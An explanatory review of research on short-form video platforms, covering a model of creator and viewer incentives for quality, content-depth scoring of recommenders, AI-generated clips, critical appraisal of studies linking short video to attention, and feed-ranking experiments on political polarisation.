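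Passive viewers watch videos at random. Selective viewers pay a cost, $c_A$, to search. They watch careful videos first and turn to careless ones only if they run out. Let $x$ be the share of creators who make careful videos and $y$ the share of viewers who are selective. If there are enough careful videos to fill a selective viewer's time ($x \ge \sigma$), the model gives

$$\text{viewer's gain from selecting} = m\sigma(1-x)(b_H-b_L) - c_A,$$

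$$\text{creator's gain from care} = \frac{r\,n\,y\,\sigma}{x} - c_H.$$

The viewer's gain shrinks as $x$ rises, because a viewer choosing at random is then more likely to see a careful video. The creator's gain depends on $y$, because passive viewers watch careful and careless videos equally often. If careful videos are scarcer ($x < \sigma$), the viewer's gain becomes $mx(1-\sigma)(b_H-b_L) - c_A$ and the creator's becomes $r\,n\,y(1-\sigma)/(1-x) - c_H$.

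Suppose that nobody makes careful videos and nobody searches for them. A creator who takes more care spends $c_H$ and gets no extra views, and a viewer who searches spends $c_A$ and finds no careful videos. Neither has a reason to change, so low quality is a stable outcome whatever the other numbers are.

It need not be the only one. The viewer's gain is greatest when careful videos exactly fill a selective viewer's time ($x = \sigma$). If even that gain is negative, or

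$$m\sigma(1-\sigma)(b_H-b_L) < c_A,$$

quality collapses from any starting point. Neither $r$ nor $c_H$ appears in this condition. Raising pay per view won't prevent the collapse, and nor will making careful videos cheaper, because the problem is that searching isn't worth the viewer's trouble.

When searching is worthwhile, a very small share of selective viewers can sustain a large share of careful videos. One of the paper's examples has 20 creators and 100 viewers, and each viewer can watch half the videos. A view pays 1, a careful video is worth 3 more than a careless one, and careful production and selective viewing each cost 2. In the resulting equilibrium, 93% of videos are careful, although fewer than 4% of viewers are selective. Those viewers watch only careful videos, which brings in enough to cover the extra cost of making them. If pay is low compared with the cost of care, all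 viewers may become selective while only some creators take care. Even that outcome requires many careful videos or selective viewers at the start.

These results assume that every view pays the same, which is close to how the Shorts pool works, but sponsors and paying fans may reward quality directly. The model also assumes that creators imitate whatever earns most, whereas some people make careful videos because they enjoy it.

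The model also keeps the search cost fixed, however rare careful videos become. Suppose a viewer watches 200 clips a day, a careful clip is worth 1 more than a careless one, and the search cost is 50. Searching would be worthwhile as soon as 51 careful clips existed, even among TikTok's 34 million daily uploads. Finding 51 clips among 34 million is much harder than finding them among 200, so the model probably makes recovery from low quality look too easy on a very large platform.

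The model doesn't include video length either, but length probably matters. Choosing a 15-second clip takes about as long as choosing a 20-minute video, but a good choice improves only 15 seconds, so people have less reason to be selective about clips. Aparna Pappu, who leads Shorts, describes a similar appeal in *The exec behind YouTube Shorts says ‘decision fatigue’ is driving people to* (Hinchliffe, 2026). She said watching Shorts on a television is "a nice way to not have to decide what you want to watch" for someone who just needs "a chuckle".

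The assumption that fits YouTube least is that passive viewers see videos at random. A recommender that could recognise quality would find good videos for them without any effort on their part. Chen and colleagues model a single platform that rewards better videos with more exposure. The platform also shows some people videos that aren't worth their time, because the extra audience encourages the creator to work harder, which benefits everyone else who watches. Creators below a certain level of ability get no audience, and niche topics can disappear. When advertising becomes more profitable, the platform relies more on paying able creators in cash and makes fewer of these unwanted recommendations.

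In that model, exposure raises quality because the recommender rewards what viewers value. If it instead rewards clips that people finish on impulse, creators will put the same effort into making clips that are hard to stop watching.

### Measuring depth

Researchers can't tell from views and categories whether videos have become shallower, so they need to score depth itself. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a seven-level Content Depth Score based on theories of learning.

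| Level | What the video mainly does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Amuses, moves or impresses the viewer |
| 1 | States a fact or opinion without saying why |
| 2 | Explains a single idea |
| 3 | Shows how to do something |
| 4 | Explains causes, conditions or how a system works |
| 5 | Weighs evidence or competing explanations |
| 6 | Builds a general principle that applies elsewhere |

Five people with backgrounds in computer science and psychology scored a sample of videos separately. They then rescored the videos they disagreed about, and the researchers took the median score. Six language models scored the same sample. Qwen3.7-Max came closest to the human scores overall, matching them exactly for 78% of videos, and the researchers used it to label a collection of about 150,000 videos.

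The language model scored each video from its caption, category and speech transcript, without the images, so a silent demonstration of how to tie a knot gets no score. The researchers also tested whether superficial features affected the scores. Padding transcripts with meaningless words hardly changed them, and relabelling shallow videos with a serious category had no effect. But relabelling 46 deep videos as entertainment changed the scores of about a quarter of them by one or two levels. A physics explanation posted under "Comedy" might therefore get a lower score.

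Most of the videos scored 0 or had too little text to score. The researchers then trained 13 published recommenders on a week of activity by 10,000 users and measured the average depth of the 20 videos each system ranked highest for a user. On a scale from 0 to 100, the systems scored between 6.7 and 7.6, while videos picked at random scored 6.6. All of these scores are below half a level on the seven-level scale, though the researchers counted unscored videos as 0, which pulls the averages down.

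In tests by Deng and colleagues, all 13 recommenders chose slightly deeper videos from the full collection than chance would. On a smaller version of the data, eight chose deeper videos than chance would, four chose shallower ones and one tied. Deng and colleagues conclude that recommenders favour shallow content, but the lists were shallow mainly because the collection was shallow. That collection comes from people using a real short-video platform. The platform's own recommender had presumably chosen much of what they saw, and video creators there had been making what it rewarded. Engagement ranking could therefore have made the whole supply shallower, and a comparison with random picks from that supply would miss this effect.

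A platform could add a depth term to its ranking formula, and comparing the 13 systems gives a rough idea of how much accuracy it would lose. MGCN, the system that best predicted which videos users would engage with, put 2.65% of those videos in its top 20. FITMM, which had the deepest lists, put 2.41% there. Switching from MGCN to FITMM would raise average depth by 10% and lower accuracy by 9%. On the smaller data, the same 10% gain in depth lowers accuracy by 15%. Neither system was built to find depth, so one that was might lose less accuracy for the same gain. In absolute terms, the gain is only about a twenty-fifth of a level on the full data.

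A low score isn't a fault in itself. Even a very funny clip would score 0, and someone who opens Shorts for a laugh after work loses nothing by watching it. The score is useful for comparing videos on the same subject over time, such as whether those about vaccines or mortgages explain less than they did in 2020. No such study has yet combined the depth scores with the upload histories that Violot and colleagues collected.

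### Where long video has held up

Short videos have grown longer. YouTube raised the limit for Shorts from 60 seconds to three minutes in October 2024, and TikTok has paid creators for videos of more than a minute. The extra time lets creators explain more, but YouTube's Shorts pool pays them nothing extra for doing so.

People also still watch long programmes. Viewing of video podcasts on televisions and similar devices rose by 75% in a year to 700 million hours in October 2025, according to Mobile Dev Memo's *Alphabet Q4 2025 earnings*. Little Dot Studios found that average views per video had evened out across short, long and very long videos by 2025, as Tubefilter (2026) reported. But by June 2026, people were also watching two billion hours of Shorts a month on televisions, almost three times the podcast figure from eight months earlier.

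More recent data suggest that people now spend less time on each long video they watch. Tubefilter's *Are YouTube viewers treating long-form videos like Shorts?* (2026) describes a study in which Metricool, a company that sells social media tools, analysed 799,718 videos. Views of long videos rose by 76% in a year, but total watch time rose by only 11%, so the average view was about 37% shorter. Metricool attributes this to viewers treating long videos like Shorts and moving on quickly.

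The same figures are compatible with no change in how loyal viewers watch. Suppose 100 views used to last ten minutes each, for a total of 1,000 minutes, and a year later there are 176 views and 1,110 minutes. If the original 100 still last ten minutes, the 76 new ones average less than a minute and a half, and could come from people who would never have opened a long video before. Creators may earn less in either case, because advertisements in the middle of a video earn nothing from people who leave early. Metricool found that advertisements shown on YouTube had fallen by 51%.

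A short clip can also send people to the longer work. *Pirating Foes or Creative Friends?* found that when condensed clips of films and programmes were taken down, demand for the full-length originals on a major streaming service fell by about 3%, apparently because the clips had made the originals more visible. The effect was stronger for better works and for those with more fascinating storylines. YouTube similarly presents Shorts as a way for creators to reach other earnings, including advertising on long videos, in Google's *One year in, revenue sharing on Shorts shows that sharing your passion*.

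Whether a clip leads people to watch the full video may depend on how its creator cut it. *Lotus* (2025), a paper on software for shortening videos, compared 20 long YouTube videos with the Shorts their creators had made from them. The originals averaged 18 minutes and the Shorts 47.5 seconds. Thirteen Shorts showed one striking moment, which leaves viewers a reason to watch the rest. The other seven summarised the whole video, so a viewer might reasonably skip the original.

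Short explainers can also teach something. Violot and colleagues' sample contained nearly 800,000 Shorts in the education category, and a clip of under a minute can reach level 3 on the depth scale by showing how to fix a tap. The company cites a 2025 survey in which 93% of American viewers aged 18 to 27 agreed that YouTube helps them learn new skills. That question covered all of YouTube, not just Shorts, and viewers' agreement is much weaker evidence of learning than passing a test on what they watched. For a simple repair, a Short may be better than a ten-minute video that gives the same instructions at the end, but 50 seconds is not enough to explain both sides of a disputed medical trial.

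### When clips cost almost nothing to make

Everything so far depends on a person spending at least some time making each clip. Software that generates video from a written request removes most of that time. In December 2025, more than a million channels a day used YouTube's AI creation tools. Earlier that year, Meta had launched Vibes and OpenAI had launched Sora, both feeds of AI-generated video. In such feeds, the company pays for the computing that generates the clips, an expense YouTube avoids when creators film and edit their own.

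PPC Land cites December 2025 research that found low-quality or AI-generated material made up roughly a third of a new user's Shorts feed. The figure combines two categories that overlap only partly, since people made bad clips before AI and can use AI to make good ones. It also describes a feed with no viewing history, so regular users who skip such clips may see fewer.

*After One-Click Video* (2026) compares these clips to breakfast stalls that use ready-made ingredients. Each stall is useful, and its owner can run a business without knowing how to cook, but a city's food trade changes when nearly every new restaurant is a breakfast stall. The paper argues that easily made clips will also break the method platforms use to find good videos, which is to show each new upload to a few people and promote it if they respond well.

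An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose a platform has a million trial views a day for new clips. Viewers finish good clips 60% of the time and poor ones 40%, and the platform promotes any clip that more than half of its trial viewers finish. With 1,000 good clips and 9,000 poor ones, each gets 100 trial views, and about 87% of promoted clips are good. If AI raises the number of poor clips to 199,000, each clip gets only five trial views, so many poor ones pass by luck and only about 1% of promoted clips are good.

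Real platforms have other information besides five views, such as the creator's record and the clip's content. They could also run more trials, but viewers would then spend more of their time watching bad clips. AI might help by recognising careful work before anyone has watched it. In Chujyo and colleagues' model, making searching easier is one of the few changes that can prevent a collapse.

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised in January 2026 to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content by building on the company's systems against spam and clickbait. In August the company announced that, from February 2027, a channel will receive money from the Shorts pool only in months when it has had at least 10 million qualifying views over the previous 90 days. PPC Land suggests that this could discourage channels that produce clips cheaply but never find a large audience.

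It could also favour volume. A channel that posts 100 generated clips a day reaches 10 million views if each clip gets about 1,100, provided YouTube doesn't exclude them under its rules on repetitious content. Someone who makes one careful Short a week needs about 770,000 views on each.

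## Short video and attention: a meta-analysis of 71 studies and the experiments

Watching a hundred short videos in a row might leave people less able to concentrate afterwards, even if every clip were carefully made. Some critics think the damage lasts. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt has described "the global destruction of the human ability to pay attention". If he is right, the competition for users' time leaves them worse off in a way that watch time doesn't measure.

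"Attention" can mean several things, and researchers test them differently. Sustained attention is the ability to stay focused on a dull task, such as proofreading for an hour. Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back an impulse, such as reaching for a phone that has just buzzed. Prospective memory is the ability to remember to do a planned task while busy with something else, such as taking a pill during a workday. Some researchers instead record how long people stay on one screen before switching to another, which is a habit rather than an ability.

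### The fall from 150 seconds to 47

The most quoted figures on shrinking attention come from Gloria Mark, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine. In CNN's *Your attention span is shrinking, studies say. Here's how to stay focused* (2023), she said that average attention on a screen was two and a half minutes in 2004, about 75 seconds some years later, and 47 seconds now. In an interview for the University of California, she told Schelenz that the first figure came from a study she ran in 2003, before Facebook and smartphones existed.

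These are averages of how long people stayed on one screen before moving to another. According to an article on the website Silicon Canals, the people in the 2003 study were office workers, and the median in the later data was 40 seconds. An accountant who switches between a spreadsheet and an invoice every 40 seconds may be concentrating hard on a single job. The figure also depends on how work is arranged, since a task that needed one program in 2003 may need five today.

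TikTok can't have caused the fall, because Mark's average settled near 47 seconds in studies from about 2016 onwards, and TikTok didn't reach the United States until 2018.

### What the meta-analysis found

The main evidence on short video itself is a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies with 98,299 participants. The average correlation between short-video use and cognition was −0.34. It was −0.38 for attention and −0.41 for inhibitory control.

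A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that people who use more short video tend to score lower. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. For attention, the correlation is −0.38, so the share is 0.38 × 0.38, or about 14%. The other 86% of the variation in people's attention is not associated with how much short video they use. With this correlation, about 62 of every 100 people in the heavier-using half would also be in the less attentive half, compared with 50 if short video use and attention were unrelated.

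That is a moderate link by the usual standards of psychology, but it rests on far fewer than 71 studies. Brown (2025), in *Study*, an article for the magazine Reason, points out that only 14 of the 71 measured cognition, and that all 14 took place in China. Another Silicon Canals article reports that most of the 14 asked people to rate their own attention and self-control instead of testing them, that none of the 71 looked specifically at Reels or YouTube Shorts, and that results varied considerably between studies. Only one study measured reasoning, and it found no link.

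Far more studies (61) measured mental health, and their average correlation was weaker, at −0.21, which explains about 4% of the variation. The correlation was strongest for stress (−0.34) and anxiety (−0.33), and was −0.23 for both depression and loneliness. Nguyen and colleagues found no significant link with body image or self-esteem, possibly because the feeds show a wide range of people and subjects.

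### Why "addiction" predicts more than minutes

The correlations depend heavily on how researchers measured use. Some asked how long people watched. About half used addiction questionnaires, which cover problems such as loss of control and interference with daily life. Others measured "intensity", meaning how emotionally attached people were to the apps.

| Measure of use | Correlation with cognition | Correlation with mental health |
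|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Addiction questionnaire | −0.37 | −0.32 |
| Intensity | −0.55 | −0.14 |

Time spent watching short video is associated with only 4% of the variation in cognition. Brown argues that if short video damaged people's minds, watching more of it should do clearly more damage, and thinks it more likely that people with poor self-control become compulsive scrollers.

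This is a good argument, but errors in the data weaken it. People are bad at estimating their own screen time, and random errors push a correlation towards zero. If reported time correlates at 0.5 with actual time, and actual time correlates at −0.40 with attention, then reported time would correlate with attention at only −0.20, the figure in the table. Phones record actual screen time, but researchers have seldom used those records. *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026), a review of 42 studies of people aged 25 or under, found none that used records from devices or apps.

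The addiction questionnaires have the opposite problem, because they can create part of the correlation themselves. A student who says she can't stop scrolling, and on another form says she struggles to control her impulses, may have described the same difficulty twice. Sometimes the overlap is explicit, as in *Academic burnout in the TikTok era*, which measured declining concentration with items such as "I frequently have trouble concentrating on other tasks after using short video apps." Someone who never opens the apps can't sensibly agree with that, however poor their concentration is.

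Laboratory tasks avoid this overlap. In *An 8-week 24-form Tai Chi intervention on cognition in Chinese college students*, students who overused short video did worse than others on two standard tasks. One required them to respond to some signals but not others. The other, the Stroop task, requires people to ignore a distracting feature, usually by naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour. The gaps were 0.42 and 0.38 standard deviations, equivalent to correlations of about −0.2 if the groups were of similar size, or roughly half the average correlation in the meta-analysis.

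Another laboratory study, *Regular Exercise Correlates With Enhanced Self‐Control and Prefrontal Function*, found that time spent on short video didn't significantly predict accuracy on a test of inhibitory control. The estimate was −0.129, but the study was small, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.2. That range includes both no link and one as strong as Nguyen and colleagues' average.

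Even a perfectly measured correlation wouldn't show what caused it. Most of these studies are cross-sectional, meaning that researchers measured each person once. Heavy users would have weaker attention if short video weakened it, but also if people with weak attention found the feed harder to leave. *From attachment anxiety to short video addiction* treats weak attentional control as a starting point for compulsive use, and says each then makes the other worse. General social media use could also explain part of the link, and only about one in ten of the studies in the meta-analysis accounted for it.

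The evidence on young people has the same weakness. Of the 42 studies that Ebster and colleagues reviewed, 88% were cross-sectional. Thresholds for excessive use ranged from two to seven hours a day. Ebster and colleagues rated their confidence as "low" for 12 studies and "very low" for the other 30.

### Testing people straight after they watch

Researchers can get around the problem of direction by deciding who watches what. *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions* (Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, with 60 people in Germany. Participants saw strings of letters on a screen and pressed one key for real words and another for nonsense. They also had to remember an intention, which was to press a special key instead if the German word for blue, purple or green appeared. After 176 trials, 16 of them with a colour word,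 they took a ten-minute break and then did the task again.

During the break, some participants scrolled through their own TikTok feed, some scrolled through their own Twitter feed, some watched one ten-minute YouTube video, and the rest rested without a screen. Accuracy on the colour words fell from 80% to 49% in the TikTok group and didn't fall significantly in any other group. The TikTok group could still tell words from nonsense as well as before, so they could do the main task but often forgot the extra instruction.

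The paper describes the TikTok group's 49% score as close to guessing, which overstates the failure. Someone who had completely forgotten the instruction would have pressed the ordinary key for a real word every time and scored zero, so a score of 49% means the group remembered about half the time.

A bigger problem is that the experiment didn't assign people to apps entirely at random. To give everyone a personalised feed, Chiossi and colleagues assigned each participant either to rest or to whichever of the three apps that person used most. The TikTok group therefore consisted of only 15 people, all of whom already preferred TikTok. The groups also seem to have differed from the start. The resting group scored about 95% after the break, and since its accuracy had hardly changed, it must have begun well above the TikTok group's 80%. This doesn't explain why the TikTok group's score dropped,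 but it might also have dropped after another kind of break.

Two later experiments found effects in the same direction. Barton and Smyth (2025), in *Context-switching in short-form videos*, gave 45 people a similar task and varied how freely they could switch between clips. Prospective memory got worse in the group that could switch without limit and improved in the group with limited switching. Practice might explain some improvement, but the groups were small, so this surprising improvement needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

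Zhai, Guo and Wang (2026), in *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory*, used a larger sample of 106 Chinese students and longer viewing. Half watched short videos on their usual app for 40 minutes. The others watched long videos and had to watch each one for at least ten minutes. Both groups then judged the colours of words while remembering to press the space bar for certain cues. The short-video group responded correctly to 47% of the cues and the long-video group to 62%. Each student saw only four cues, so the averages were about 1.9 and 2.5 cues.

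Zhai and colleagues tested the theory of attention residue, which holds that part of a person's mind stays on the previous activity. It predicts that short video should harm memory for cues that are hard to notice but not for obvious ones. Instead, the students did worse on both kinds by similar amounts. In a second experiment, with 64 students and a single cue word, the result was 51% against 60%, not a significant difference. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a single cue protects people from the effect. But a 9-point gap in a small sample isn't reliably different from a 15-point gap in a larger one, so both results could reflect the same modest effect.

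The researchers didn't preregister the study, meaning they didn't publish their planned analysis before collecting the data. They also excluded students who completely forgot the intention or did very badly on the main task. Of the 14 excluded, nine had watched short videos and five long ones, so the published gap may understate the real one.

The effect looks real across these experiments, but smaller than the first result suggested. With 15 people in a group, only a large difference is likely to be statistically significant, so small studies that report an effect tend to exaggerate it. The 15-point gap is therefore a better guide to the size of the effect than the 31-point drop.

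Evidence for other kinds of attention is weaker. In a master's thesis, *Attention in the Age of Tiktok*, Sutrisno (2025) had 110 TikTok users either watch their own feed or assemble a jigsaw puzzle for ten minutes. They then took a test that separately measures alertness, directing attention to a place, and resolving conflicts between signals. The two groups didn't differ significantly on any of the three, and recent TikTok screen time didn't predict the scores either. A study of this size would usually detect an effect of half a standard deviation but could easily miss a smaller one.

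Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Swiping Disrupts Switching*, found a narrower effect, on how people prepare to switch tasks. They randomly assigned 72 students to 30 minutes of short videos, a nature documentary or sitting quietly. The students then saw a series of digits, each with a symbol that told them whether to judge it as odd or even, or as above or below five. The groups didn't differ significantly in overall speed or accuracy. But when the symbol appeared half a second early, the other two groups used the time to prepare for a change of task, while the short-video group didn't benefit.

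The statistics behind that last result appear to contain a mistake. The published calculations fit an experiment in which 24 people each completed all three conditions, but Luo and colleagues divided 72 people into three separate groups. The reported significance level of 0.011 isn't trustworthy, and a corrected analysis might make the result stronger or weaker.

San Diego State University's news service (SDSU, 2025) describes research in which people focused less well on reading after using TikTok, whether or not they considered themselves easily distracted. The researchers warn students that watching a few clips between reading assignments may make it harder to return to the text.

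### Going without, and following people over time

A brief lapse after watching doesn't imply lasting damage. A run tires the legs for an hour but strengthens them over months, so we can't infer even the direction of a long-term effect from one session. Nguyen and colleagues use a theory that does predict lasting harm. *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health* (Dolan, 2025) describes the theory as one in which people become used to fast, stimulating clips and respond less to slow tasks such as reading, while the rewards of the feed make them more impulsive. If the theory is right, the amount of watching should matter, yet time spent had one of the weakest links in the meta-analysis.

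The best test would be to randomly assign people to give up short video for weeks, then measure their attention. In the closest trial, *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) had people install an app that cut off all internet access on their phones, not only short video, for two weeks. They measured sustained attention with a task in which pictures gradually fade into one another and people must respond to most of them but not to a few.

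Attention improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing. Castelo and colleagues also put the gain at about a quarter of the difference between healthy adults and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Depression symptoms also fell, by 0.56 standard deviations of the within-person change.

Many participants didn't keep to the block. *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that 57% installed the app and only a quarter lasted the full two weeks. Ferdinand notes in an account of the research that people who kept to the block for at least ten days had better attention and mental health before the trial. The participants also knew that the study was about smartphones, and someone who expects to be sharper after two weeks offline may try harder on the second test.

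The trial blocked email, news, games and every other online use of the phone as well as short video. If short video caused only part of the harm, removing it alone would help less. People might also replace it with something similar, as the Chicago students did when they cut down on TikTok and Instagram. That is much harder to do when the whole mobile internet is blocked.

Researchers have also reduced people's social media use to study outcomes other than attention, such as mental health. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, 295 people completed a one-week break during which their average use of five platforms fell from 1.9 hours a day to 0.5. The study shows that researchers can use phone data to track how far people reduce their use, which few studies of short video have done.

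Studies that follow the same people can at least show which change comes first. *Algorithmic short-video music consumption and academic related functions* surveyed university students three times about the music they consumed through short videos, their attentional control and their studies. Over both intervals, students who consumed more at one survey had lower attentional control at the next, after allowing for their starting level of control. But several paths in the other direction were also significant, so students' ability to manage their studies predicted their later consumption.

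This supports the idea of a vicious circle better than a single survey could. It still can't rule out a third cause, such as a stressful term that first increases someone's scrolling and then weakens their concentration. Long-term studies are also scarce. Ebster and colleagues found only two longitudinal surveys among the 42 studies they reviewed.

### Switching, content, sleep or the people themselves

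The experiments and the surveys may be measuring effects with different causes. Lost sleep and a preference for short video among distractible people are both plausible explanations for the link between heavy use and poor attention in everyday life. But lost sleep can't explain why people forget an intention after ten minutes on TikTok, and the preference can't easily explain the results of Barton and Smyth or of Zhai and colleagues, since the researchers decided who watched what.

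Sleep may matter a good deal. *Association of Short-Form Video Use With Attention Control and Sleep Quality*, a study of medical students, cites evidence that people who use screens at night fall asleep later and sleep less well. A tired student will do worse on tests of attention and may also find it harder to put the phone down. If the feed kept the student awake, it still caused the harm, but an earlier bedtime would fix the problem without changing the videos.

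The evidence suggests that rapid switching causes the short-term effect. In Chiossi and colleagues' experiment, Twitter changed the subject quickly but was mostly text, while the YouTube video stayed on one subject. Neither had a measurable effect, so the combination of video and switching might be necessary. Barton and Smyth then varied the amount of switching within short video and found that it mattered. In *Swiping more, thinking less*, swiping through the feed, rather than the content of the videos, made people less likely to question a wrong first intuition, partly by making them feel less positive.

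PsyPost's *The illusion of learning from short videos* describes another experiment, in which students spent ten minutes watching the same travel facts presented either as separate short clips or as one continuous documentary. Those who saw the clips did worse on a surprise quiz immediately afterwards. The quiz tested memory of the videos, so the result is evidence about learning from clips, not about concentrating on something else later.

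If switching is the cause, a platform can't avoid the effect by choosing better clips, and every company that copied TikTok's format has the same problem. A platform could slow its feed with longer videos or pauses, but it would risk losing users to a rival that didn't. If content were the cause, engineers could address the effect by changing the weights in the ranking formula.

### What brain scans can and can't show

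Brain-scan studies often make the case against short video sound more certain than the behavioural evidence does, but they have the same problems of small samples, overlapping questionnaires and unclear causal direction.

Yuanyuan Gao and colleagues scanned the brains of 111 Chinese college students. Those with higher scores for short-video addiction had more grey matter in the cerebellum and the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in processing rewards. The study compared different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone's brain changed, although Dolan describes the differences as "structural changes". Students with more grey matter in those areas may already have been more drawn to short video. More grey matter also isn't obviously a sign of damage.

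The same study identified 521 genes whose activity in a reference atlas of the brain correlated with the map of grey-matter differences, 288 positively and 233 negatively. As Ebster and colleagues explain, the researchers never measured the students' own genes, so the result can suggest ideas for later research but isn't evidence that short video affects how genes work.

Another study recorded the brain's electrical activity in 29 Austrian students as they watched for rare shapes among common ones. Those who reported more than four hours of short video a day had a weaker response about 300 milliseconds after a rare shape, which may mean they gave it less attention. This group had only 14 students, and the researchers relied on the students' own estimates of their viewing.

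In a study led by Guanghui Zhai, people who often liked and commented on short videos were less alert to sudden signals, according to PsyPost's *Active short video use linked to altered attention and brain connectivity*. The link was weaker for people who only watched, although critics usually blame passive watching. Zhai's team found no clear relationship with executive control, the part of their test closest to inhibitory control. In Nguyen and colleagues' abstract, inhibitory control had the strongest link to short video use of any kind of cognition. Zhai's team also scanned 115 of the participants and found that active use was associated with particular patterns of connection between brain regions, but this doesn't show which came first.

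Claims about dopamine, a chemical involved in reward and motivation, go further beyond the evidence. Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, told DW that endless scrolling makes the brain less sensitive to reward, so people need more videos "just to feel normal". Marlene Ebster, who led the review of 42 studies, told DW that there is still too little evidence to conclude that short video causes "brainrot" or extreme dopamine effects. The scans of grey matter, blood oxygen and electrical activity described here don't measure dopamine. A stronger test would be to randomly assign some people to give up short video for several weeks, scan all participants before and after, and check whether any change in the brain accompanied better attention.

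## Political polarisation: experiments that changed the feed

A feed that weakens concentration mostly harms its users, but one that also makes them hate their political opponents harms people who have never opened the app. Critics usually argue that ranking by engagement shows people more divisive material, that this material makes them dislike their opponents more, and that short video has this effect at least as strongly as feeds of written posts. Most of the experiments concern Facebook and Twitter, which became X in July 2023, and very few have tested short video.

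The argument is about affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the opposing political side. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarisation is easy to confuse with one-sided exposure, which describes what a feed contains. A Democrat who sees only calm videos by other Democrats has a one-sided feed but may not come to dislike Republicans. A feed in which both parties insult each other is more balanced but probably creates more dislike. People can also change their opinion of a war, or their vote, without disliking anyone more.

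### Which posts engagement ranking selects

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown the person, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as reposting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Participants rated all the tweets in a mixed order. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either feed, so the comparison isolates the effect of ranking.

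The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile towards a political side than the chronological ones, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They left readers feeling worse about their opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Anger differed most, by 0.47 for all tweets and 0.75 for political ones. If anger scores followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time.

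The full effect of ranking could be larger than the effect measured in these experiments, because ranking also influences the chronological feed. People follow accounts that ranking has shown them, and writers learn which posts get engagement, so the posts in both feeds may have become angrier over the years.

It is less clear that hostility itself attracts the engagement. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that people on X engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. Ranking could therefore increase hostility just by showing more political posts. That doesn't explain why Milli and colleagues found extra anger even among political tweets. People may spend time reading an insult without liking or reposting it,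 and Twitter's ranking also counted time spent.

Ranking on X also changed who was talking about politics more than how much political content appeared. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded the first 100 posts in users' ranked and chronological feeds in the summer of 2023. Political posts made up 47% of the chronological feeds and 50% of the ranked ones. Posts from news organisations fell from 27% of the chronological feeds to 11% of the ranked ones, while those from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Entertainment accounts gained the most, from 42% to 52%.

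### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but the political ones lower (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that ranking increased the time people spent on the site, so for political tweets at least, time spent didn't reflect what people said they wanted.

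The researchers used these answers to simulate a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest. The tweets in this feed were happier than those in the engagement feed, and less angry, partisan and hostile.

Almost all of the drop in hostility in the stated-preference feed came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed at about the same level, and the feed contained fewer tweets by opponents. For example, if a Democrat wants to see a tweet mocking Republicans but not one mocking Democrats, following those preferences halves the amount of mockery and leaves all of it aimed at Republicans. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the stated-preference and engagement feeds in how readers felt about either party.

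Giving users the posts they say they want can leave them as hostile as before, because they want some of the hostile posts. However, the simulation had few tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had selected about half of them, so it may have had hardly any civil posts by opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no more one-sided, though the researchers, rather than the users, chose that rule.

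### What changing the feed did to people's views

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some consenting users a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook, and more than 20,000 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. Guess and colleagues report that these users saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The change had no detectable effect on affective polarisation or political attitudes.

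Piccardi and colleagues made a narrower change. They wrote a browser extension that intercepted a person's X feed, and a language model scored each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

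Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts to three or more years of the long-term rise in American partisan dislike. The comparison makes the shifts sound large mainly because that rise has been slow, at around 0.6 degrees a year. In surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness also fell when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose when they saw more, but neither effect remained in the survey after the experiment.

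Gauthier and colleagues used X's existing setting for choosing between a ranked feed and a chronological one. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in 2023. Neither switching the ranking on nor off changed affective polarisation.

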